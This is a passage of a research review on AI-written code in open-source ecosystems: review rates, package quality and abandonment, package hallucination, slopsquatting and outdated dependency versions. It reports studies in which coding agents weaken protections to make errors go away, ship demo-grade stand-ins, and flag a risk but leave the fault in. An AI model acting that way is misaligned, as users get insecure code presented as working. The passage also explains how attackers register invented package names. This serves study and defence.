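Bodkin and colleagues sorted merged pull requests into three groups. The first contains all those from 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They call these accounts fleet operators because such volumes suggest automation, though they did not check whether the code came from AI. The second group contains the other pull requests in which they found a trace of AI, such as a marked commit, an AI account as the author or a branch name of the kind that AI tools create. The third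 contains the rest.

Traceable AI use rose from about 3% of pull requests in late 2025 to 17% in the second quarter of 2026. The latter figure is higher than Nesbitt's 5% partly because one marked commit marks the whole pull request, and partly, no doubt, because people who build AI tend to use it. The 17% is a minimum because OpenAI's command-line coding agent leaves no trackable mark by default, and projects that squash several commits into one when merging can erase the marks.

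Contributors were also submitting far more code. Among 337 people who were active in all four quarters studied, the median rose from about 6,300 changed lines in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. The increase was 202% for those with detected AI use and 132% for those without, some of whom were probably using AI undetected. However, the counts include machine-generated files and leave out anyone who slowed down or quit, which would make the increase look larger.

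The next table shows how human review changed. The last two columns are calculated from Bodkin and colleagues' monthly totals. Comments include only those that people other than the author attached to particular lines.

| Pull requests | Share with a human review | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed request | Comments per reviewed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected, January to March 2024 | 77.5% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
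| No AI detected, June 2026 | 78.8% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| AI detected, June 2026 | 71.2% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |
| Fleet operators, June 2026 | 19.8% | 0.80 | 732 | 0.59 |

Outside the fleets, people still reviewed most pull requests, including those with AI marks. The gap of eight percentage points in review rates between marked and unmarked requests depends on the averaging method. Suppose one repository merges 900 AI-marked requests and reviews 60% of them, while another with the same number of core contributors merges 100 and reviews 90%. The pooled rate is 63%, but weighting the two repositories equally gives 75%. When Bodkin and colleagues weighted repositories by their number of core contributors, the June rates were 78.1% for marked requests and 78.2% for unmarked ones. The pooled gap therefore seems to come from repositories that merge AI-marked requests in bulk, not from a general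 tendency to merge AI code without review.

The fall in comments is more worrying. Reviewers left less than half as many comments per line in June 2026 as in early 2024, on pull requests both with and without AI marks. Most of the fall came from pull requests getting larger, since comments per request dropped by only about a quarter. A reviewer who writes one comment on 600 lines has probably read them less closely than one who writes one or two on 370, although the extra lines may include generated files that need little reading. AI could also have caused the decline on unmarked requests, because some may contain undeclared AI code or because reviewers have more code to review overall.

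Some other projects review AI-written code much less often. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (similar to bookmarks). They found that 61% had no review, and that AI had usually done all the reviewing on the rest. People took part in reviewing only 16%.

That figure looks less damning when pull requests are compared within the same repositories. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues had both agent and human pull requests, 29% of the agents' requests and 35% of the human ones had no review. A person took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the human ones. The projects' general habits evidently mattered more than who had written the code. However, 26% of human comments on the agents' requests in these repositories were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human requests.

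### Unrecorded review

Some maintainers object when researchers assume that changes without a visible review were never reviewed. Imtiaz and Williams asked the maintainers of 945 packages about their results and received 96 replies. About half agreed fully with the analysis, a third agreed in part and the rest disagreed. Seven replied that someone had reviewed the changes, in an internal tool or in a discussion that the software had missed. Eight objected that the measure made no sense for them because they were the only maintainer. Fifteen complained that the changes affected only documentation or settings.

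Those replies mostly concern review by a second person. It is harder to study whether people privately read the code they generate with AI, and the best evidence is self-reported. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. In the survey, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, and 56% said they inspected the list of changed lines. Only 21% said they relied on another developer to check the code. If these answers are accurate, much of the checking is not publicly recorded.

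These survey answers may be too flattering, since few people like to admit to carelessness. Even so, nearly half did not claim to review most of the code carefully, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with their agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers explain in interviews why review is hard. One described his understanding of code he had not written as "very surface level". Others felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else.

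Developers also discard a lot of AI code before anyone else can see it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 working sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. A person presumably read and rejected some of the rest. But agents also overwrite their own drafts, so the figure does not measure how much of the surviving code anyone read.

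*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) examines 118 project policies on AI, 88 of which require human oversight of contributions. A contributor can comply by reading the code privately, but the repository record will not show whether they did.

How much a missing review record means depends on the project. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, somebody reads 50 of them, and 40 of those 50 get an approval on GitHub. Somebody read only 10 of the 60 changes without an approval, so a missing approval lowers the chance that somebody read a change from 50% to 17%. Now suppose the publisher of plaindates also makes 100 changes and reads 50. She works alone, so none of her changes gets an approval, and a missing approval is no evidence of whether she read a given change because the chance is still 50%.

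### One-maintainer packages and visible review before AI

Solo publishers like her are the norm. In August 2025, Open Source Security (2025), a blog and podcast, counted single-maintainer projects using data from the index ecosyste.ms. Of 11.8 million projects, about 7 million had one maintainer and another 4 million had no maintainer count, so about nine in ten projects with a known count had only one. Even among the 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month, about half had a single maintainer.

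That count was made after AI assistants came into use but before the surge of 2026. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) had already found that a significant proportion of the packages that others depend on had only one maintainer each.

Records of code review were scarce too. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, collected automated security scores for 832,422 npm packages and 191,483 PyPI packages. They found signs of code review in 30% of the npm packages and 34% of the PyPI packages. The test was lenient, since a package could pass even if only some of its last 30 commits showed review.

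Even these shares overstate review across the registries as a whole, because the scores cover only packages with an accessible GitHub repository. Roughly 17% of the 1.49 million or so packages on npm at the time had a GitHub record of any review, as did roughly 18% of the approximately 365,000 on PyPI. A few of the others may have used another hosting site.

The most popular packages did better, but much of their changed code still had no recorded review. Imtiaz and Williams examined up to ten recent updates for each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each registry and calculated the share of changed code with a recorded review. The share in the median update was 52.7% on PyPI and 5.9% on npm. In 23.7% of the PyPI packages and 42.0% of the npm packages, none of the updates examined had any reviewed code. Review on npm may be undercounted because many packages contain converted code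 that the program could not trace to a commit, but excluding updates with untraceable files barely changed the median.

None of these studies counted packages that had both one maintainer and no recorded review. But the two go together almost by definition, since a sole maintainer has no colleague to approve their changes, so only outside contributions can receive a visible review. Zahan and colleagues also found projects with several contributors and no recorded review. So if most new packages in 2026 show no visible review, they resemble most packages from before ChatGPT.

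### Popular repositories and the mass of new packages

Nesbitt's scan covers the packages that matter most to users, but it provides little evidence about the thousands that now appear each week. A package enters his sample only after many others depend on it, which usually takes years. His PyPI figures come from 451 repositories, about half the number of new packages PyPI gained each day in May 2026.

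The sample is also tiny compared with all the code on GitHub. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who put the rate at 275 million commits a week in April 2026, compared with 1 billion in all of 2025. At that rate, GitHub receives as many commits in 22 minutes as Nesbitt's scan covered for a whole year.

AI use is probably more common in new packages than in old, popular ones, because an assistant can write a whole new package, while a bug fix in a ten-year-old library has to fit into code that other people know well. The em dashes in npm READMEs also suggest this, since at least 26% of new READMEs appear to be AI-written, though READMEs and commits are not directly comparable. These counts leave out any new package that has no public repository.

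Visible review is probably rarer among new packages as well. Bodkin and colleagues repeated their analysis on 332 repositories that had been active in every quarter they studied. In June 2026, people reviewed 75% of AI-marked pull requests in these established repositories, compared with 71% in the full set. The difference was larger for fleet operators, at 44% compared with 20%. Newer and less active repositories therefore had less visible review, even among organisations with staff and money. A person who publishes a first package alone will usually have no one to ask for a review.

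## Code quality and upkeep of AI-written packages

A lack of review does the most harm when code is faulty and nobody repairs it later. There is little direct evidence on whether AI-written packages have more faults or are repaired less often than others. Most researchers have studied AI-written code in GitHub repositories or web applications, and their results apply only partly to packages.

### What a malware scanner finds on PyPI

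The programmer Rushter develops hexora, a tool that scans packages for malicious code as they arrive on PyPI. In *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*, he attributes the 30% rise in weekly releases since 2025 to AI and calls many recent packages "purely vibecoded".

These packages often use Python's eval and exec functions, which run text as code, where they could easily avoid them. If plaindates put each date into a line of Python and passed the line to eval, it would work with ordinary dates, but somebody could type code into a web form instead of a date, and plaindates would run it.

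Malware authors also use commands such as eval to hide harmful code. Hexora ignores a plain eval but flags a package that passes sensitive data to it or seems to disguise its code. Some vibe-coded packages do these things for no good reason. One edited Python code as text, then ran it through eval along with all the user's environment variables, which often include passwords. Another stored code in a database as base64, an encoding that people can't read, then decoded and ran it. Rushter points out that the database could have held the plain text. A person has to investigate each false alarm, so catching real malware takes more work as such packages multiply.

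Rushter also lists packages with hundreds of releases in a single day. Esdd-client had 389 on 3 March 2026 and 392 the next day, and muxi had 251 on one day in January. He calls this abusive but does not show that AI wrote these packages. Automated build services could produce just as many releases.

Rushter gives no controlled comparison either. He does not explain how he recognised vibe-coded packages or count how often human-written ones misuse eval. He mainly notices packages that his scanner flags for strange code. Many of these are tools for building AI agents, which he thinks is one reason they run text as code. His examples show that badly written AI packages reach PyPI, but not how common they are.

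### Faults in AI-written code on GitHub

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared AI code with human code, though in repositories rather than packages. They tracked the lines that coding agents and people added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded when and why later commits changed or removed them.

Agents' lines of code lasted about as long as human lines overall, but bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. An automated checker also found 1.5 times as many serious security weaknesses per line in the agents' code. Some of the "human" code probably had undeclared help from AI, which would make the measured gap too small.

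Xia and Miller also found that later commits changed agents' lines more often, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The relative rate was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of pull requests merged this way. This result was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

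In a much larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automated checkers on 302,600 AI-marked commits to Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, the main languages of PyPI and npm. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the problems introduced, 89% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. In the latest version of the code, 22.7% of all the problems they introduced were still there. The study did not compare these commits with human ones, which also add problems, so its figures cannot show which kind of code is worse.

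*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* examines code quality starting from known bugs. The researchers applied eight detectors to comments and one, DetectCodeGPT, to code. DetectCodeGPT inserts extra spaces and line breaks and compares how predictable a language model finds the code before and after. The researchers did not know whether a person or an AI had written any of the code in the eight repositories they studied. DetectCodeGPT flagged 82% of one repository's code from 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, as likely AI-written. When the researchers lowered its threshold by 20%, it flagged over 90% of the code in every repository.

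They then ran the detector on files with known bugs from a separate collection. It flagged 10.79% of the bugs from a national vulnerability database and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, an automated bug-finding service. The researchers call these percentages small, but that depends on what share of all files in the same projects the detector would flag. If that share were 5%, the figure for the national database would be about twice what we would expect. If it were 40%, both figures would be much lower than expected. The study does not report this share, so it provides no evidence either way on whether AI-written code has more bugs.

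Tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right answers, are another sign of quality. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) found tests in 52.8% of 335 GitHub repositories whose owners described them as vibe-coded. The share was 57.0% among repositories with a similar mix of languages, ages, commit counts and stars, a difference that could be due to chance, and 94.6% among GitHub's most popular repositories. The comparison with similar repositories is more relevant to new packages, because most of them are small. However, those similar repositories may include many AI-written projects. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that over 75% of new GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026.

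The share of vibe-coded projects with tests has also risen, from 18% of those created in February and March 2025 to 72% of those created in October and November 2026, perhaps because agents now write tests to check their own work. But a test helps only if its expected result is correct. An assistant that ignores the day-first setting in plaindates may also write a test whose expected result for 03/04/2026 is 4 March instead of 3 April, and the faulty code will pass.

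### Vulnerabilities in vibe-coded applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 AI-written web applications and found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of them. They started with 74,800 GitHub repositories that contained traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept those where AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. Further filters for size and documentation left 9,041 applications, 96% of which were web applications. They chose the 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were running on public websites.

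Two AI tools, each given two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. The researchers used AI to help remove duplicates and false leads, and two of them checked the remaining 1,287 reports by hand. They agreed on 1,186 vulnerabilities in 182 applications and rated the severity of about two thirds as critical or high. They traced all 1,186 to eight failure modes.

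| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The agent leaves out a protection that nobody asked for, such as checking input | 658 (55.5%) |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent uses a stand-in, such as fake encryption, that is good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not in others that need it | 110 (9.3%) |
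| Function-fix side effects | The agent gets rid of an error by weakening a protection | 100 (8.4%) |
| User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step, such as keeping private files out of a public repository, to a user who may not know about it | 72 (6.1%) |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent marks a task as unfinished and never returns to it | 50 (4.2%) |
| Hallucination | The agent relies on a function or technical property that does not exist | 13 (1.1%) |
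| Insecure instructions | The agent carries out an unsafe request | 9 (0.8%) |

More than half of the vulnerabilities arose because the code lacked protections that nobody had requested. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) had already found that users rarely requested such protections in real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

The wording of a request can greatly affect how often an agent writes vulnerable code. Deng and colleagues recreated 70 of the original tasks and had an agent repeat them. After a short, plain request, the original vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. When they added that the code should be ready for production, the rate fell to 11.0%. A detailed technical request raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the details too literally. In about a fifth of the runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent pointed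 out the risk but left the fault in.

Deng and colleagues did not audit any human-written applications, so the 91.0% cannot show that vibe-coded ones are worse. Beginners who build websites by hand make security mistakes too. Deng and colleagues also selected applications based only on who wrote the code, so some may have been reviewed privately. That seems unlikely for most of them, since the median application had 8,254 lines of code and only 8.39 days between its first and last commits.

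### How far applications can stand in for packages

The 91.0% is a poor estimate for packages in general, because web applications have accounts, private records and untrusted visitors, and many packages have none of these. Failures to check who a user is, or what that user may see, made up 43% of the vulnerabilities. A package like plaindates has no accounts, so it could not have these faults, but a package that connects an AI model to a company's database could.

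The failure modes generalize better than the percentage. Someone who asks an assistant for a version of plaindates is unlikely to specify that it should reject a "date" a million characters long. If the assistant does not add a length limit itself, one such input could freeze the user's program.

Packages can also have faults that applications do not. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes a security check for AI-written code, warns that AI tools overlook which files end up in a published package. Users don't tell an assistant which files to leave out, and tests do not fail because a package contains an extra file. Settings in separate files can each look fine but together cause an npm package to reveal its original source code. The publisher of plaindates could also upload a file of her own passwords with the code by accident. The npm tool can list a package's contents before publication, but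 somebody has to run that command and read the list.

### How researchers measure abandonment

A package also needs someone to fix bugs and keep it working as Python or its dependencies change. Abandonment is hard to measure because a package without new releases may be finished. A package that already parses dates correctly, for example, might need no changes for years. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) classed about 61% of npm packages and 57% of PyPI packages as abandoned, without trying to separate finished packages from neglected ones.

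Most measures of upkeep use a period of inactivity, but its length varies a lot. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) uses an automated score that depends on a PyPI package's activity in the past 90 days. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) sets the limit at 180 days without a commit, and *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (2026) sets it at twelve months.

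Panter and Eisty compare a project with its own past instead. They count commits over 24 months and then over the following 18, leaving out trivial ones. If r₁ and r₂ are the monthly rates in the two periods and d is the number of days since the last commit, the development score is

min(1, r₂ / r₁) × e^(−d/180)

Suppose plaindates had two commits a month in the first period and one every two months in the second, with the last one 180 days before the end. The commit rate fell to a quarter, and the second factor is about 0.37, so the score is about 0.09 out of 1. This score makes up 55% of the final result. Another 35% reflects how promptly maintainers deal with pull requests, which helps to separate finished projects from neglected ones, since the maintainer of a finished package may still respond to them. The remaining 10% comes from details such as stars. But if nobody sends plaindates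 pull requests, the final result depends almost entirely on commits.

Inactivity can also be temporary. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software, found that projects that seemed abandoned often became active again, but 11.5% of the apparent revivals consisted only of automated commits or a single burst of activity. As more maintainers use coding agents, commits will become weaker evidence that a person is looking after a project.

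### Packages from early 2026

It is too soon to know how well publishers will maintain the packages from the surge of early 2026. A package released on 1 March and then ignored would have shown no activity on the 90-day measure by 30 May and passed the 180-day limit by 28 August. Under the twelve-month rule, it could not count as dormant before March 2027. Panter and Eisty's method needs 42 months of history, which the package would not have until September 2029. Their formula would today treat the package as if its pace had never dropped, because the package has no earlier commits for comparison.

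Early signs of how well these packages are maintained are mixed. The speed-up that Malo and colleagues measured on PyPI was almost as large among packages that had a second release within 90 days, so many publishers returned at least once. Deng and colleagues found only 8.39 days between first and last commits in the applications they studied, which looks much worse, but the figure partly depends on when they collected their data. An application started eight days before the collection would count as an eight-day project even if its developer worked on it for another year.

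Survival analysis, a method common in medicine, avoids this mistake by recording that such a project lasted at least eight days. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* used it for 27 projects, five of which were still active. A fair study of packages from 2026 would need the same method and a comparison with earlier packages, because abandonment was common before AI. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites earlier findings that 15% of widely used npm packages were abandoned within six years, and that over half of 1,127 projects from four software ecosystems became inactive within four years, so it would not be new if half of the packages from 2026 were inactive by 2030.

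Most of those packages could disappear with little effect on anyone else. Tsakpinis and colleagues modelled how changes in upkeep spread through PyPI's dependencies and found that 0.1% of 718,750 packages accounted for about 80% of the effect. The danger is that a few new packages will become popular and their publishers will then lose interest. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) describes research which found that most projects that rely on an abandoned npm package never remove or replace it.

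### Whether AI makes upkeep cheaper

AI could also make maintenance easier. An assistant that can write plaindates in an hour can probably fix its date error in minutes, so a volunteer might keep maintaining a package she would otherwise have dropped.

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) compared 508 files that agents had created in 100 popular repositories with 508 human-written files from the same projects and period. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files, and over six months the changes to them were smaller. They had 181 bug-fixing commits, compared with 284 for the human files.

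Fewer changes do not necessarily mean better code, as Sawada and colleagues acknowledge. Developers may avoid files they do not understand, or the files may be unused. Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code needs more bug fixes is stronger evidence, because they compared code within the same project and accounted for file type.

People also still do much of the maintenance. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, people made 83% of the later commits to files that agents had written. In Xia and Miller's more recent data, agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agents' code. Agents may have taken on more maintenance between the two samples, but the studies identified AI commits differently, and one counted commits while the other counted lines. Neither measured the hours people spent, which would be needed to estimate the cost of maintenance.

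Both studies also chose projects that people already maintained. Xia and Miller required at least ten commits a month, which would exclude most packages with a single maintainer. For a package that someone made in an hour on a whim, the effort a repair takes may matter less than whether the publisher reads the bug report. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic model, predicts that maintainers will have less reason to maintain their packages. Many of them benefit when users read their documentation and discover their paid services. If AI assistants use the packages on people's behalf, downloads can rise while visits to the documentation fall.

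A publisher can set up an agent to handle routine maintenance automatically in the repository, but such arrangements often do not last. *GHAgentCI* (2026) estimates that 20% of repositories with automated agent jobs drop them within three months and 44% within a year. Some owners may have moved the work to another tool, and some removals were group decisions, as when 32 R package repositories dropped their jobs on the same day.

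## Experiments on how AI assistants choose and install packages

Coding agents also install packages on people's behalf. PyPI and npm don't review packages before publication and most publishers work alone, so whoever installs a package is often the first outsider to judge it. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, write that millions of developers install packages every day without verifying the name, source or contents. They think developers' main protection was the brief look before pressing Enter, when they might notice a misspelled name.

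A coding agent can remove even that brief look. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to build a booking form, and the agent decides it needs a package for reading dates. The agent generates a package name, perhaps picks a version, and runs the install command. The programmer may approve the command with one click or may have told the agent not to ask. If the agent names a package that doesn't exist, picks a version with a known security hole, or installs an impostor's package, the programmer may never find out.

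### Whether assistants check where a package came from

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked AI assistants to install research software and recorded whether they looked at its origin first. Shan deposited the hypothesis, rules and analysis plan before running any trials, which prevents a researcher from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

The software came from six open-source projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each project, and most of the copies contained one or more trust signals, which are files that help a user find out where software comes from:

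- a software bill of materials, which lists the components of the software
- a signed release, whose cryptographic signature shows which key signed the file
- a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source repository and build process produced the release
- a channel declaration, which states which accounts and addresses speak for the project

One copy of each project had none of the four added signals, and another had all four. Two copies had a signature or an attestation from the wrong identity, as a forged release would. Another reproduced contradictions in the project's own metadata, such as an out-of-date archive record.

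The main study tested three models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small open model that Shan ran on an ordinary computer. Each model was tested with and without a step that asked for approval before every command. Every trial ran in its own isolated environment, and logs recorded the files the assistant opened and the commands it ran, so Shan did not have to rely on the assistants' own accounts.

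In nine of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the assistant opened a trust signal before deciding whether to install. It never ran a command to verify one, so it could not have noticed the forged signatures. All nine trials used Claude Sonnet 5, and in three of them the assistant never reached the install step. Shan also ran 194 trials with the more capable Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6, and in only one of those trials did a model open a signal before installing. Fable 5 cost about ten times as much per trial as Sonnet 5 and opened no signals in 50 trials.

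The approval step made no clear difference, but a script granted all 4,498 requests, so the study did not test what happens when a person reads a request and refuses it. Shan also points out that the study used only six projects and one fixed prompt, and that the assistants installed a local copy instead of fetching a package by name from a registry. The assistants had no internet access, so about two thirds of the installation commands failed, mostly because other packages were missing.

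The task gave the assistants little reason to be suspicious, since the user had already chosen the software and supplied the files. Most of the nine positive trials involved faasm, a project that lacks the usual Python packaging files. Sonnet 5 may have come across the signals there while working out how to install it.

The audit can't show that assistants check less than people do, because Shan did not test any people, and probably few programmers open a bill of materials before they install something. But a programmer who assumed her assistant had verified a package's origin would have been wrong in every trial.

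### Package hallucination

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, which researchers call package hallucination. Spracklen and colleagues began the first large study of this problem in February 2024. They used 16 models to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names the models produced against the lists of packages on PyPI and npm.

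The researchers collected package names by searching the models' answers for install commands, asking each model which packages its code needed, and asking it which packages would help with the original question. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names in all.

When the researchers gave a model the same prompt ten more times, about 45% of the package names it had invented came back every time. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were right about 80% of the time when asked whether a package they had invented was real. Further training on examples without invented names cut one model's rate of invented names by over 80%, but the quality of its code fell noticeably.

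The rate at which models invent packages depends heavily on the model and on what counts as invented. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, at least two of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. The figure would have been 32.3% if it had included modules that come with Python and don't need installing. Giving the models retrieved information reduced the rate to 11.5%.

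### Five newer models and a corrected count

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the study by Spracklen and colleagues with five newer models. In April 2026, Churilov gave each model the original prompts, about half of them from the programming site Stack Overflow and half written by AI, and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the first three.

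| Model | Invented share of package mentions, versions 1–3 | Invented share of package mentions, version 4 | Answers with an invented name, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.62% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.41% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.89% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.10% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code in 31.5% of cases, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package.

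The earlier versions overstated the rates, mostly because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. Programmers install the image package pillow, for example, but load it with "import PIL". Churilov's original method would look for a package called PIL, fail to find it and count correct code as a hallucination. Version 4 removed 296 mentions from the count for Claude Haiku 4.5. Of these, 189 were import names like PIL, and 51 were real packages missing from the old lists that Churilov had used.

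For version 4, Churilov checked the names against the live registries. A name counted as absent only if two separate lookups failed to find it, and failed again at least 12 hours later. A name still counted as invented if somebody created the package after the model named it. Churilov also withdrew an explanation for Haiku's low rate after discovering that the model had not used extended reasoning, contrary to what earlier versions stated. The corrections make the new figures more credible, though rarer packages whose import names differ from their package names may still inflate them.

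GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the older study, had a rate of 3.59%, almost the same as Haiku's 3.63%, but the two studies' methods differ too much to show that commercial models barely improved in two years. Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models for lists of packages, while Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines, and applied a correction for import names that the older figures lack. The evidence that the gap between commercial and open models has disappeared is a little more convincing, because DeepSeek's 4.80% is so far below the older study's 21.7% for open models, but it comes from one open model that is much larger than many that people run themselves.

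All five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. The earlier versions reported 127. Of the 104, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which use an informal name for a package, or that they apply a naming pattern where it doesn't hold. Either would explain why switching to another company's model doesn't avoid the error.

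### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package name that AI models tend to invent, to reach people who follow the models' recommendations. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Instead of relying on people to mistype a package's name, an attacker can now rely on a model to give many people the same wrong name.

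Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect users once an attacker has registered a name that an assistant made up. Suppose an assistant recommends a package that nobody has published. On Monday the install command fails, and no harm is done. On Tuesday an attacker registers the name and uploads malware. On Wednesday the assistant recommends the package to somebody else, and the command installs the malware. An existence check would have blocked only Monday's attempt, which was harmless anyway. Spracklen and colleagues point out that comparing a model's answers with a current list of packages has the same weakness.

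Churilov found that about six months after the five models invented 2,282 different package names, people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. An existence check in November would have accepted those 25, the only ones anybody could install, and rejected the other 2,257. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Most of the others were published packages whose code Churilov did not inspect, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers away.

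The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware, so the danger is real. However, attackers in documented campaigns have also used plausible invented names without any sign that a model suggested them first.

The list of names that all five models had invented became public by accident on 30 April 2026, so Churilov could also test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. By November, people had registered one of the 104 names on the corrected list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in each case. With such small numbers, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

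Attackers can't register every name. PyPI's security staff told Churilov that 41 of the PyPI names on the earlier list could still be registered under their list of prohibited names and their rules on similar names. If a name is available, the user check can still help, because an assistant's claim that everybody uses a package is doubtful if the package appeared last week.

### Outdated versions with known vulnerabilities

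A real package from an honest publisher can still be unsafe if the assistant picks an old version. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow. In one test, each model had to write a version number beside each package it imported. In another, it wrote a separate requirements file, the usual place to list a Python project's dependencies.

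When the models wrote version numbers beside the imports, between 36.7% and 55.7% of tasks had at least one package version with a known vulnerability, depending on the model. When they wrote a requirements file, 21.8% to 44.3% did. The models tended to choose versions that were popular in the past. They chose the same version of requests, a package for fetching web pages, 75% of the time, although more than 50 versions exist. The median version they chose was released 9 to 31 months before their training data ended.

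When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues filled in the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of the 2,728 packages in its requirements files, yet 281 of its tasks counted as vulnerable. So in at least 105 of these tasks, the vulnerability must have come only from a version that the researchers had filled in.

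The problem is much smaller in the test with version numbers beside the imports, where GPT-5.4 left out about 115 versions. In that test, 462 of the 1,000 tasks counted as vulnerable, so the model itself chose a version with a known vulnerability in at least 347 tasks.

These percentages are also higher than they would be for packages in general, because Wang and colleagues used only questions about packages with at least one recorded vulnerability. A program may never use the vulnerable part of a package, and many of the chosen versions would not have run at all. In 124 to 472 of the tasks, depending on the model, the versions given beside the imports could not be installed together.

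Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions cut the share of tasks with vulnerable versions by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models the share rose. Giving them a list of safer versions reduced it to between 10.9% and 27.6%. Most of the vulnerabilities were public before the models' training ended, but a model apparently cannot match a version number to its security record from its training alone.

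An agent can look up the current version of a package. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Claude agent listed outdated versions in 29% of runs and the DeepSeek agent in 39%, but neither did so in the 61 runs that used the expected PyPI or npm package. They usually added those packages with a command that fetches the latest version. For GitHub Actions, a service with no such command, they relied on memory and listed an outdated version every time.

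Sharma and colleagues counted any version older than the latest as outdated, whether or not it had a vulnerability. Also, 61 runs are too few to rule out occasional mistakes. Still, the results suggest that Wang and colleagues' study overstates the problem for current agents on PyPI and npm. The study remains relevant to people who copy code from a chatbot.

Always installing the latest version also has a risk. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes a malicious release, an agent that always installs the newest version will install it immediately, while a programmer who waits a week may hear about the attack first.

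### Whether AI chooses better packages than people

Staltz says AI mostly chooses better packages than people would, but he offers no test of this. The studies of invented package names and old versions don't refute him, because they didn't give people the same tasks. People also mistype package names and leave old versions in place. Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 81.5% of software systems had outdated dependencies.

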